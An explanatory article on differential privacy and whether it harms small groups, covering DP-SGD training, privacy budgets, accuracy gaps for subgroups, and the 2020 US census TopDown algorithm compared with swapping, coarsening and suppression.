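# Does privacy-preserving training make models worse for small groups?

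## What does differential privacy promise, and how is a model trained under it?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical definition of privacy for published statistics and trained models. A computation satisfies it if the output is about equally likely with or without any one person's data. The usual method is to cap how much each person can contribute and then add random noise. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006. Since then, the US Census Bureau has applied it to the 2020 census, Apple has used it to collect data from phones, and Google has used it to train next-word suggestions for its phone keyboard. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that was trained entirely under DP. The noise lowers accuracy, and since 2019 several research teams have found that accuracy often falls more for small groups than for large ones.

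People accept the drawbacks of private training because a trained model can reveal its training data even when nobody publishes the data. Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?*, an interactive explainer from January 2022, gives an example in which two models each learn a line that separates red dots from blue dots. Their training sets are identical except for one isolated dot in the upper left, which is red in one set and blue in the other. The two lines run very differently near that dot, so anyone with one of the models can work out the dot's colour. If the colour stood for someone's vote, they could learn that vote. Attackers have also extracted credit card numbers from language models.

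Deleting names does not solve this, since the isolated dot never had one. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe how Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's records in 1997 in a medical database with the names removed. She matched gender, ZIP code and birth date against the voter roll, and estimated that those three facts are enough to single out 87% of the US population. DP treats every fact about a person as identifying, so nobody has to decide which ones are.

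### The definition

A randomized computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

M can be a noisy count or an entire training run. The datasets x and y are neighbours, meaning they differ in one person's contribution. S is a set of possible outputs, such as "all models whose line passes to the left of the isolated dot". Pr is the probability over the random choices inside M, so the formula compares how often M would produce an output in S if someone ran it many times on each dataset. The inequality must also hold with x and y swapped, so one person's data can neither raise nor lower that probability by much.

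The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any output. Leaving δ aside, adding the record can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8. If an output that would harm someone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising without their record, adding the record can raise that chance to at most 1.1 in 10,000 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1 and nearly 30% at ε = 8. The same factors limit what an attacker can learn. An attacker who is 50% sure that a certain record was in the data can, after seeing the output, become at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1 and 73% sure at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which on its face is almost no protection.

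Yet budgets of this size are normal in machine learning. Google's Spanish keyboard model had ε = 8.9. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide by Google researchers, calls ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for many applications, but does not treat a larger value as sufficient evidence of anonymity on its own. It defends the middle tier partly because the definition guards against an attacker who knows every other record and has only one yes-or-no question left to settle. Researchers have also measured the leak directly by attacking models. The measured leak is close to the theoretical limit when the attacker sees every update during training, but far smaller when the attacker sees only the finished model's predictions. This makes ε = 8 more defensible than the factor of 2,981 suggests, but the reassurance is based on known attacks and is not guaranteed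 by the formula.

The term δ is a small allowance for failure. Near and Darais show its danger with an extreme case, a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. This procedure still meets the definition once δ exceeds 1/n, so practitioners set δ well below 1/n. When the Gaussian noise used in private training misses the stated ε, it still meets a somewhat larger ε rather than losing all protection.

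Some inferences remain possible under any privacy budget. If differentially private statistics show that most people named Joe like a certain kind of latte, an observer can guess that a particular Joe does too. His own record hardly affected the finding, so DP does not protect him from the guess.

### Whose contribution counts as one

The guarantee depends on what counts as one person's contribution, a choice called the unit of privacy. Near and Darais illustrate it with a coffee stand that sold 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single sale, the guarantee hides whether this customer bought 609 or 610. It does not hide whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because the two cases differ by far more than one sale. If the unit is all of one customer's purchases, the guarantee hides that too.

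A guarantee for single records extends to several records, but it weakens quickly. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a model with ε = 2 per training example, to which each user may contribute up to 20 examples. For a whole user, the guarantee is ε = 40, which is close to meaningless, and δ grows from 10⁻²⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A text corpus has no natural records, so the standard method protects one training sequence. A guarantee for sequences of 128 tokens (word pieces) therefore differs substantially from one for sequences of 32 tokens, even at the same ε. Two published budgets are comparable only if their units match. The definition of neighbouring datasets must match too, because at the same ε, a guarantee is roughly twice as strong when neighbours differ by replacing a record as when they differ by adding or removing one.

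If one person's data can shift the odds of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, five people's data together can shift them by at most e^(5ε). At ε = 0.1 that is a factor of about 1.6, so an analysis that hides each of the five also largely hides the fact that the five exist. For 5,000 people the limit is e^500, which restricts nothing. A strong guarantee for individuals therefore limits what anyone can learn about a very small group, but still allows them to learn a lot about a large one.

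The definition of DP does not cover accuracy. A program that ignores its data and always prints the number 7 satisfies DP with ε = 0. Members of a small group get the same privacy guarantee as members of the majority, but the errors they face can differ widely. With ε = 1, the standard noise puts a count of people off by 1 on average, which is 5% of a group of 20 and 0.005% of a group of 20,000. The noise does not depend on the group's size, because it already has to hide the most exposed person in the data. When NIST announced its final guidelines in March 2025, co-author Gary Howarth remarked that small groups "tend to stand out more", so protecting them may take more noise. An agency that worries about small groups can choose a smaller ε, but the extra noise also makes those groups' own figures less accurate.

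### One step of private training

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For each training example, the computer calculates a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. It doesn't limit the length of each gradient, so a single unusual example can dominate the average.

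In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues adapted this procedure for deep networks by adding a cap and noise. The result, DP-SGD, is still the standard method, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the step in essentially the same form. The developer chooses a clipping norm C, which is the maximum length allowed for one example's gradient, and a noise multiplier σ. The following example works through one step for a toy model with two parameters, C = 1 and σ = 1.

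1. Sample a batch. Each training example enters it at random with the same small probability. Suppose four examples come up.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately. Let them be (0.5, 0), (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2) and (−6, 8).
3. Clip. A gradient g of length ‖g‖ becomes g · min(1, C/‖g‖). The first three are shorter than 1 and stay as they are. The fourth has length 10, so it shrinks to (−0.6, 0.8), which keeps its direction and loses nine tenths of its length.
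4. Sum the clipped gradients, which gives (0.6, 1.4). Without clipping the sum would have been (−4.8, 8.6), and the fourth example alone would have reversed the sign of the first entry.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, here 1, to each entry. If the draw is (0.7, −0.3), the sum becomes (1.3, 1.1).
6. Divide by the batch size, which gives (0.325, 0.275).
7. Update. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two parameters fall by 0.0325 and 0.0275.

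Differentially private training must clip each example's gradient before summing them. Many developers clip the averaged gradient for reasons unrelated to privacy, but that doesn't limit any one person's share of the average. Once no example can move the sum by more than C, adding noise of scale σC is enough to obscure whether any one example was included.

In the toy batch the noise is about as large as the signal, but real batches are much bigger. With 5,000 examples whose gradients broadly agree, the clipped sum can approach a length of 5,000, while the noise on each entry still has a standard deviation of 1. This is why private training needs large batches and a lot of data. It also suggests a problem for rare groups, because few examples in the sum have gradients like theirs.

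### How the budget adds up

Every training step uses the data again and adds to the total privacy loss. The simplest way to bound the total is to add up the ε of each analysis, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1. Over thousands of training steps, this sum becomes too large to be useful, but two features of DP-SGD allow a tighter bound. First, any given person is probably missing from a particular batch, and this uncertainty multiplies a step's privacy loss by roughly the sampling ratio, which is the batch size divided by the dataset size. Second, the privacy loss in each step is random and rarely reaches its worst case at every step of a run, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

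Abadi and colleagues designed the moments accountant, a method for tracking privacy loss, to exploit this. For batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run. Later accountants give even tighter bounds. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, with a million training examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is 0.59 after one pass through the data and 4.62 after a hundred passes, so a hundred times as much training makes ε about eight times as large.

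The noise multiplier, the sampling ratio and the number of steps determine ε, the bound on total privacy loss. The clipping norm, C, does not affect ε because the noise scales with it. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) explains that the bound covers the release of every intermediate model as well as the last one.

Published privacy budgets often somewhat understate the actual privacy loss. Many developers shuffle their data and work through it in order, yet report an ε that is valid only for random sampling. Ponomareva and colleagues call this practice common but inaccurate. Trying out several settings on the same private data also uses up privacy budget, and few authors count it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that they left repeated runs out of the ε they reported in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*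 (2019), the study that started the debate about small groups.

### Measuring what a subgroup loses

A subgroup is a part of the population or data that shares a trait, place, language or class, and that the evaluator measures separately. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two subgroups under the same model. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of the subgroup with the lowest accuracy. Both metrics describe a single model, so to measure the effect of private training, the evaluator also needs a baseline model trained without privacy protection.

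Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, make the comparison in terms of loss. The excessive risk of a subgroup a is

R_a = E[L(θ̃; D_a)] − L(θ*; D_a)

Here D_a is the subgroup's data, L is the average loss on it, θ* is the parameters that minimize the loss without privacy, and θ̃ is the private parameters. The expectation E averages over the noise, since two private runs on the same data yield different models. Tran and colleagues then measure how far each group's excessive risk is from the whole population's. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, use the same idea with accuracy in place of loss. They call the accuracy that a group loses to private training its privacy cost, and the difference between two groups' costs the privacy cost gap. Researchers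 in this field call a nonzero gap a disparate impact of privacy, a technical term distinct from the legal doctrine of the same name.

The table compares three cases. The first is invented. The second comes from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who trained a model at ε = 6.23 to recognize handwritten digits, using 500 examples of the "8" and about 6,000 of each other digit. The third is a hypothetical case from *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023). All figures are percentages or percentage points.

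| Case | Accuracy without privacy (group A, group B) | Accuracy with privacy (A, B) | Gap without privacy | Gap with privacy | Privacy cost (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 90, 80 | 85, 75 | 10 | 10 | 5, 5 |
| Digits "2" and "8" | 99, 97 | 98, 77 | 2 | 21 | 1, 20 |
| Hypothetical | 90, 80 | 70, 70 | 10 | 0 | 20, 10 |

In the first case, the 10-point gap existed before private training, which lowered both groups' accuracy equally, but an auditor who saw only the private models might attribute the gap to privacy. With the digits, privacy did widen the gap, from 2 points to 21. The hypothetical case would pass an audit for equal accuracy, although privacy lowered group A's accuracy twice as much as group B's. Equal accuracy didn't help group B either, because worst-group accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

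Measuring excessive risk requires training the baseline and, ideally, training the private model many times. Tran and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each point in one of their experiments, which is feasible for a small model but not for a large one. The choice of quality measure can also change the conclusion. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict from personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. DP-SGD widened the gap between men and women in accuracy, but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks true cases above false ones.

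## What did added noise do to census figures for small communities?

The 2020 US census is one of the largest uses of differential privacy so far. Because it produces counts and trains no model, the harm to small groups is easier to trace than in machine learning. The counts also affect people directly, since states use them to draw voting districts and the federal government uses them to allocate at least $675 billion a year.

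### Why the Census Bureau changed its method

Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households between places before publication. It then published detailed tables for every census block, its smallest geographic unit, including some blocks with fewer than ten residents. In 2017 the Bureau decided that its older methods would not withstand known attacks, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022).

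These attacks exploit the overlap between tables. *Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2022) describes a Massachusetts block where one 2010 census table counts a single resident as both White and Asian. A table covering only adults also counts one such person, so that resident must be an adult. An attacker with billions of published figures can treat them as simultaneous equations and solve for a list of residents that fits them all.

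The Census Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own 2010 publications. It fed 6.2 billion statistics into optimization software, which produced a list of hypothetical residents for each of the 6.3 million inhabited blocks. Of these hypothetical residents, 46.48% matched the age, sex, race and ethnicity of a real resident of the same block in the confidential records. The figure is 70.98% if ages can differ by one year, according to *Equitable differential privacy*. The Bureau then searched commercial data, which included names, for people with the same block, age and sex. It found a match for 45% of the hypothetical residents, and in 38% of those cases the census had recorded the same name on that block. By this count, the Bureau had re-identified about 17% of the population.

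Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people of random age and sex. A random guess of age and sex matched someone on a block 52.6% of the time. Guessing that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity of their block is correct 77.8% of the time. Together, the two guesses would match 40.9% of people, not far below the Bureau's match rate of 46.48%.

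That average mostly reflects large blocks, which are likely to contain someone of almost any description. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau's reconstruction matched just over 20% of people, while random guesses at age and sex alone succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the 20% to the published tables giving age in five-year groups, since a guess within a group is right about one time in five. But that explanation depends on the tables revealing nearly everything else. Apart from any swapped records, they show the sex, race and five-year age group of each resident of a small block almost perfectly.

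Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that a practically infinite number of resident lists fit the same tables, and that each list leads to different identifications. Muralidhar is disputing the Bureau's higher estimate, that an attacker with an accurate file of names could re-identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. Critics add that the census asks for little sensitive information, and they point to its privacy record. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case in which an outsider used decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers.

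Defenders of the Bureau's test reply that a correct guess is not always a breach. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that the Bureau means its figures to reveal a block's majority race, so a guess based on them is ordinary statistical inference. Assigning everyone the majority race never identifies a minority resident correctly. The main privacy risk to those residents comes from the detailed tables, and a small-group privacy policy has most reason to protect them. Bureau policy allowed the journal editor and referees who reviewed *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) to check its calculations on the confidential data, so there is less doubt about the match rates than about what they mean.

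### How the TopDown algorithm works

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the Bureau's replacement for swapping. The algorithm follows the nested geography of the census, from the nation to states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. The file that states use for redistricting sorts people into 2,016 categories by type of residence, voting age, Hispanic origin and race, which makes 11.9 billion counts across 5.9 million blocks. The United States has about 330 million people, so at least 97% of these counts are zero.

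The algorithm works in four steps.

1. It sets aside a few counts that it will reproduce exactly. These are the population of each state, which the Constitution requires for dividing seats in the House of Representatives, and the number of housing units and occupied group quarters (such as prisons and dormitories) in each block. The number of people living in them does not stay exact.
2. It takes noisy counts at each of the six levels, for example a county's total population and its population by race. The noise comes from a bell-shaped distribution over whole numbers. Each level uses part of the privacy budget, because every resident appears at every level.
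3. Starting with the nation, it finds the non-negative whole numbers that best fit the noisy counts and agree with the exact ones.
4. It repeats this for the states, whose figures must add up to the national ones, and then for counties, tracts, block groups and blocks.

A simpler method would add noise only to blocks and sum the results, but the errors would accumulate. Abowd and colleagues compare the two methods using a total budget just large enough to give each block count noise with a standard deviation of 1. Summing 5,892,698 such counts produces a national total with a standard deviation of about 2,400. If the Bureau instead divides the same budget equally among the six levels, the standard deviation is about 2.4 at every level. This makes the national total far more accurate but makes block counts less accurate, since their noise is more than twice as large.

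Steps 3 and 4, called post-processing, use no privacy budget because they work only with the noisy counts and the exact figures from step 1. The Bureau needed them because its existing software builds tables from individual records, and a count such as −1.3 people can't be turned into records. These steps also introduce a second kind of error.

### Random noise and systematic bias

Laplace noise, the standard noise for a count, has a standard deviation of about 1.4 at ε = 1, which is 14% of a count of 10 but 0.014% of a count of 10,000. If an agency splits the same privacy budget equally across six geographic levels, each level gets ε = 1/6, and the standard deviation rises to about 8.5, which is 85% of the small count and still under 0.1% of the large one. The census follows the same pattern because the Census Bureau adds the same amount of noise to a given table in every place at the same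 geographic level, as *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* points out.

Random noise is equally likely to raise or lower a count, so it partly cancels in sums. If 100 blocks have 10 people each and the noise in each block has a standard deviation of 1.4, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 14. That standard deviation is 14% of the count for one block but 1.4% of the count for all 1,000 people. Analysts who know the size of the noise can allow for it.

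The bias from post-processing does not cancel in this way. Suppose that 100 categories in a town are truly empty and that each receives Laplace noise at ε = 1. About half of the noisy counts come out above zero, by 1 on average, and the rest come out below. If the agency changes every negative count to zero and keeps the positive ones, about 50 people appear in categories that should be empty. If it also holds the town's total fixed, it has to remove about 50 people from the categories that have residents. A new draw of noise would change the details, but people would still move on paper from well-filled categories and places to sparse ones.

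The Bureau's own tests show this pattern. Abowd and colleagues ran the final version of TopDown on the 2010 census and compared the results with the confidential 2010 records. The table lists the errors in total population by place size.

| Place | True population | Average size of error (people) | Median error (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1 to 9 | 3.3 | +1 |
| Block | 10 to 99 | 4.8 | 0 |
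| Block | 100 to 999 | 9.2 | −5 |
| Block | 1,000 or more | 27.1 | −26 |
| County | up to 1,000 | 1.3 | 0 |
| County | 1 million or more | 2.0 | −1 |

Small blocks tend to gain people and large ones tend to lose them. An average error of 3.3 people is more than a third of the population of any block with nine people or fewer. The error depends not only on population but also on whether the Bureau chose to measure that particular place. A county with fewer than 1,000 residents has a smaller error than a block of the same size, because the algorithm measures the county's total directly and uses a large share of the privacy budget to do so.

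Racial mix also affected the counts. In the same test, block groups in the least diverse fifth gained 1.7 people on average, and those in the most diverse fifth lost 2.9. The shift is small for a typical block group of about 1,400 people, but it consistently lowers the counts of mixed areas. Under an earlier design that fitted the totals and the detailed categories together, the most diverse tracts lost 0.26 people on average. That loss fell to 0.04 when the Bureau changed the algorithm to fit the totals first.

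### What the early test files did to small places

Nobody outside the Bureau can compare the published 2020 figures with the true 2020 counts, because individual census records stay confidential for 72 years. Researchers have worked mainly with demonstration files, which the Bureau made by running successive versions of TopDown on 2010 data. The files from October 2019 and May 2020 had a total ε of 6. In April 2021 the Bureau released two versions, with ε of 4.5 and 12.2. After receiving 48 detailed comments, it settled on 19.61 for the 2020 data in June. Abowd and colleagues give 4.36 and 11.14 for the April files because they convert the whole privacy budget to ε at once, whereas the Bureau's public summaries add separate figures for people and housing.

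Some early errors were extreme. Route Fifty's *Researchers raise concerns with differential privacy use on census data* (2020) reports that an early version of the data raised the population of Kalawao County, Hawaii, a former leprosy settlement, from 90 to 716. The increase is consistent with post-processing, which pushes counts for sparse places upward. The final settings produced no comparable errors at the county level. In the Bureau's test, almost all errors for the 35 counties with at most 1,000 residents were within 3 people.

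Health researchers worried that the noise would distort death rates, which are calculated by dividing deaths by the census population. In *How Differential Privacy Will Affect Our Understanding of Health Disparities in the United States* (2020), Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery found that the proposed method changed estimated death rates more in less urban areas, and that these changes were greater for Black and Hispanic people. In *Differential Privacy in the 2020 Census Will Distort COVID-19 Rates* (2021), Hauer and Santos-Lozada applied observed age patterns of COVID-19 deaths to noisy population counts. Some of the resulting death rates exceeded 100%, which can happen when noise lowers the population count. If a county has 10 men in the oldest age group and 2 die, but the noisy count includes only 1 man in that group, the calculated death rate is 200%.

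Hauer and Santos-Lozada found the largest distortion in groups of fewer than 1,000 people, which make up 40% of all combinations of county, age and sex, and 60% of county racial groups. They recommended a larger privacy budget and advised data users to pool small groups. The Bureau raised the budget after their paper appeared, so their figures describe the proposal, not the published census. Pooling would still help with the published data, but it hides differences between small groups that a health department may want to see.

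The most detailed outside study is *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021). It compared both April 2021 files with the original 2010 census figures for voting precincts, the small areas from which states assemble districts. The average precinct differed from the original by 18 people, or about 1%, in the file with ε = 12.2, and by 33 people, or 1.9%, in the file with ε = 4.5.

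They then fitted a statistical model to the precinct errors in eight states to separate random from systematic error. On average, racially mixed and moderately Democratic precincts lost about 5 to 15 people each, while racially homogeneous and high-turnout precincts gained about as many. The model explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in the errors, so most of the error in any single precinct looked random. But neighbouring precincts often resemble each other, so their systematic errors add up. In two Pennsylvania congressional districts in and around Philadelphia, population changed by 2,151 people on average, compared with 308 for the average district in the study.

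Kenny and colleagues also used software to draw 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts from the file with ε = 12.2, keeping every district within 0.1% of equal population. By the original census figures, 9,915 of those maps broke the limit. They also simulated 10,000 maps for the school board of East Ramapo, New York, where federal courts had found that the elections violated the Voting Rights Act. On the original data, 6,774 of the maps had two districts in which most registered voters were Black or Hispanic. On the noisy data, 58% of those 6,774 appeared to have fewer, and none of the 10,000 appeared to have more. Kenny and colleagues warn against generalizing from this one small school district.

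Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the noise made voters' race harder to predict. Analysts in voting-rights cases often estimate a voter's race from the person's name, address and the racial makeup of the block. Among 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, this method, using surnames and addresses alone, misclassified 15.1% whether it used the original census or the file with ε = 12.2. They doubt that the privacy gain justifies the added error if race, the most sensitive item in the file, remains as easy to predict. However, differential privacy allows inferences like these, which rely on patterns among neighbours.

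### What the larger budget repaired

Kenny and colleagues repeated their analysis when the Census Bureau released a final demonstration file in August 2021. In the earlier file with ε = 12.2, errors in the enacted congressional districts they studied ranged from −2,153 to +2,164 people. With the final settings, they ranged from −216 to +319, which is less than 0.05% of a district of about 700,000.

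The bias against mixed precincts fell by about half but remained. Simulated maps for South Carolina's lower house and Mississippi's senate still gave misleading signs of racial gerrymandering in some districts. Kenny and colleagues doubt that any increase in the budget would remove the bias, because precincts often cut across tracts and block groups, and the algorithm controls accuracy only for the areas it measures. They suggest that the Bureau also publish the noisy counts it produces before post-processing, so that analysts can use figures without that bias.

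The Bureau gave the extra budget to tracts and block groups and reduced the allocation for blocks, the smallest areas, to protect information about where people live. It measures privacy loss in ρ, which is related to ε and adds up across levels. Between the larger April budget and the final one, the total ρ for data about people rose from 1.05 to 2.56, but the share for block-level counts fell from about 51% to 4%, or from about 0.53 to 0.10 in absolute terms. The formal guarantee became much looser overall. At ε = 19.61, one person's data could in principle change the probability of an output by a factor of about 330 million, compared with 2,981 at ε = 8.

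The amount of noise in a community's population total depends partly on how the algorithm groups areas. The Navajo Nation, for example, covers parts of many counties in New Mexico, Arizona and Utah. Under the standard geographic hierarchy, an analyst would have to add and subtract many separately noised areas to obtain its population, and the noise would accumulate. The Census Bureau therefore split every state with tribal areas into two parts, the tribal land and the rest, and gave each part its own measurements, as if it were a state. It also regrouped blocks within the algorithm to follow town boundaries more closely.

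The Bureau aimed to keep the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population within 5 percentage points of its true share in at least 95% of these areas. The original goal was to meet this target for areas with at least 500 people, but the final settings met it for towns and tribal areas with as few as 200 to 249. This is an improvement for small communities, but the target covers only the largest group in each place. A town that is 90% White and 10% Native American could meet it even if the Native American count were off by half. Kenny and colleagues suspect that this choice of target contributed to the losses in mixed precincts.

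### How the errors compare with other problems in the census

The Bureau's main reply is that the census was never exact. It misses some people and counts others twice, and follow-up surveys show that these errors differ between groups. Abowd and colleagues compare the final noise with two simulations of the ordinary errors in the 2010 census. The first models a repeat of the same census, in which block counts change by 1.5 people on average and county counts by 117. The second models the people the census missed or wrongly included, and gives average errors of 5.4 for blocks and 964 for counties. TopDown's average errors are 4.8 for blocks and 1.75 for counties.

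For counties, the privacy error is less than 0.2% of the error from missed and wrongly included people. An advocate for an undercounted minority in a large county therefore has far more to gain from a better count than from a larger privacy budget. For blocks, TopDown adds about as much error as the census already had. This comparison covers only total population, so it does not show how accurate the figures are for small racial groups within a town, which are the subject of most complaints.

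Cohen and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that redistricting remains workable. They ran the Bureau's code on individual records for Texas, which collaborators had reconstructed from the published 2010 tables. With a total privacy budget of 1 below the national level, districts of about 13,500 people in Dallas County had errors in the low hundreds, or roughly 1% to 2%. Percentage errors were much smaller for districts of about 600,000. Districts built from whole tracts had smaller errors than those built from scattered blocks, because the errors inside a whole tract largely cancel.

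Cohen and colleagues also tested whether noise would hide racially polarized voting, which plaintiffs must demonstrate to win a case under the Voting Rights Act. The usual method plots each precinct's minority share against its vote for a candidate and fits a line. In the initial analysis, noise flattened the line, which would have weakened the evidence. Most of that effect came from tiny precincts, where a small error greatly changes the minority share. When the researchers removed these precincts or weighted each one by its number of votes, the effect almost disappeared.

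These results are reassuring partly because the privacy budgets were small, but the detailed tests covered only one county and used an early version of the code. Kenny and colleagues cover more states and find larger problems, especially for small districts and strict population limits. The two studies also make different assumptions about what redistricting requires. More than half of the states make their congressional districts equal to within one person. Cohen and colleagues argue that census accuracy never justified this practice and that no law requires it. If courts accept that argument, many of the violations Kenny and colleagues count would no longer matter, but the shift of people away from mixed precincts still would.

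Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the new method. Its complaint, quoted in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024), argued in part that the noise would make it harder to draw districts that protect minority voting rights. Civil-rights advocates had also raised concerns, and Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Preliminary Report* (2021) warned about how the version then planned would affect Latinos and Asian Americans. The lawsuit also led to the first detailed description of the reconstruction test, which the Bureau had until then presented only in slides and tweets. The Bureau released the redistricting data on August 12, 2021, despite the lawsuit. Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the Trump administration has banned the Bureau from protecting its statistics with noise, so the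 next census may not use the method.

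## Did small communities fare better under other ways of protecting census data?

The Census Bureau could not have published exact figures instead of noisy ones, because an exact table for a block with one resident can break the Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality. Differential privacy should therefore be compared with other ways of meeting that duty: swapping, which was the Bureau's previous method; coarsening, which means publishing less detail; and suppression, which means withholding figures. In June 2026 the US government ordered the Bureau to rely on coarsening and suppression alone, so small communities will soon see how those methods compare.

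### How swapping works and whom it affects

In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) explain that the Bureau's swapping software selected a household in a small block and exchanged its record with that of a similar household in another block. The two households had the same number of people, so each block's total population stayed exact, but its racial makeup could change. The software was more likely to select a household if its members had unusual attributes or if few people lived on the block, because outsiders could most easily recognize such households in the tables.

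Swapping can make a small community look smaller than it is. Suppose a rural area has 95 White households and 5 Native American ones, all of the same size, and the Bureau swaps 2% of the White households and 20% of the Native American ones, which stand out more. About two White households and one Native American household are then exchanged with households elsewhere. Almost every household elsewhere is White, so the area ends up with 96 White households and 4 Native American ones. The Native American count falls by 20%, while the White count rises by about 1%. The national totals are still right because the missing family is counted in a place where it doesn't live.

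The real swapping rates and errors are harder to determine. As far as Kenny and colleagues knew in 2023, the Bureau had published no error figures for any of the three censuses that used swapping, so people using those tables could not tell how far off a small group's count might be.

### Swapped figures compared with noisy ones

In April 2023, after a lawsuit, the Census Bureau published the noisy counts that TopDown produces before post-processing, as Kenny and colleagues had suggested in 2021. They then compared the raw noisy counts for the 2010 census with the finished TopDown counts and the swapped counts originally published.

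None of the three sets of counts gives the true number of, for example, Black residents on a block, because swapping altered that figure too. But the noise in the raw counts averages out to zero over many places. If the finished counts for thousands of blocks average two people more than the raw counts, they are about two people too high on average. No such estimate is needed for total population, because the swapped files have it exactly right.

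The raw counts were unbiased but too noisy to use directly. They missed a block's population by 39.1 people on average, while the median inhabited block has only 23 residents. Post-processing cut the average error to 4.9 people in the finished TopDown counts, but it also introduced the bias against mixed areas. The raw errors were especially large for Hispanic and multiracial people. The Bureau measured Hispanic origin separately from race and gave that measurement a smaller share of the privacy budget, and counting multiracial people requires adding up several noisy measurements.

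The finished TopDown counts were about as accurate as the swapped ones for racial and ethnic groups. At block level, the typical error in the count of one racial group was about 3 people, which is more than the whole group if it has only two members on the block. Kenny and colleagues therefore advise caution with small counts from every census since 1990.

TopDown caused small shifts in total population, from large blocks to small ones and away from racially mixed areas, and swapping did not. But TopDown had the smaller bias in the largest cities, where swapping tended to overcount White residents and undercount Hispanic, Black and Asian residents, as the rural example would suggest.

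Some of TopDown's errors also repeat. When Kenny and colleagues compared two independent runs, the errors in towns' total populations had a correlation of 0.57. A town that lost people in one run tended to lose them in the other, so random noise explains only part of the error.

These findings are averages over thousands of places, and a particular community could have done much worse. The estimates of typical error for racial groups are also rough, because they depend on the very noisy raw file. Still, small racial groups do not seem to have lost much accuracy when the Bureau dropped swapping. Part of the error that looked new in 2020 had replaced error from swapping that nobody had measured publicly. Kenny and colleagues instead take the similarity between the two methods as a reason to ask how much real protection the formal guarantee adds.

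### What coarsening and suppression do to a small count

Coarsening includes rounding, merging groups and publishing ranges. Suppose a town has 20 small ancestry groups with 4 people in each, and the agency rounds every count to the nearest 10. All 20 groups appear as zero, so the table leaves out 80 people. Laplace noise at ε = 1 would put each count off by 1 on average, and the errors would partly cancel in the total. With rounding, however, the reader knows the limit of the error, since a published zero means the true count is at most 4. The agency could instead merge the 20 groups into one category, "other", which would count all 80 people but not show which groups they belong to.

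Suppression leaves a figure out of the published data, but leaving out only one often doesn't protect it. If the agency publishes a county's total for some group and the figures for four of its five towns, anyone can find the fifth by subtraction. The agency then has to withhold a second town's figure too, even if that figure would have been safe to publish.

### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau's parent agency, issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26). The order bans noise infusion, which protects data by making random changes to it, from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. It makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat the accuracy or usability of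 the statistics.

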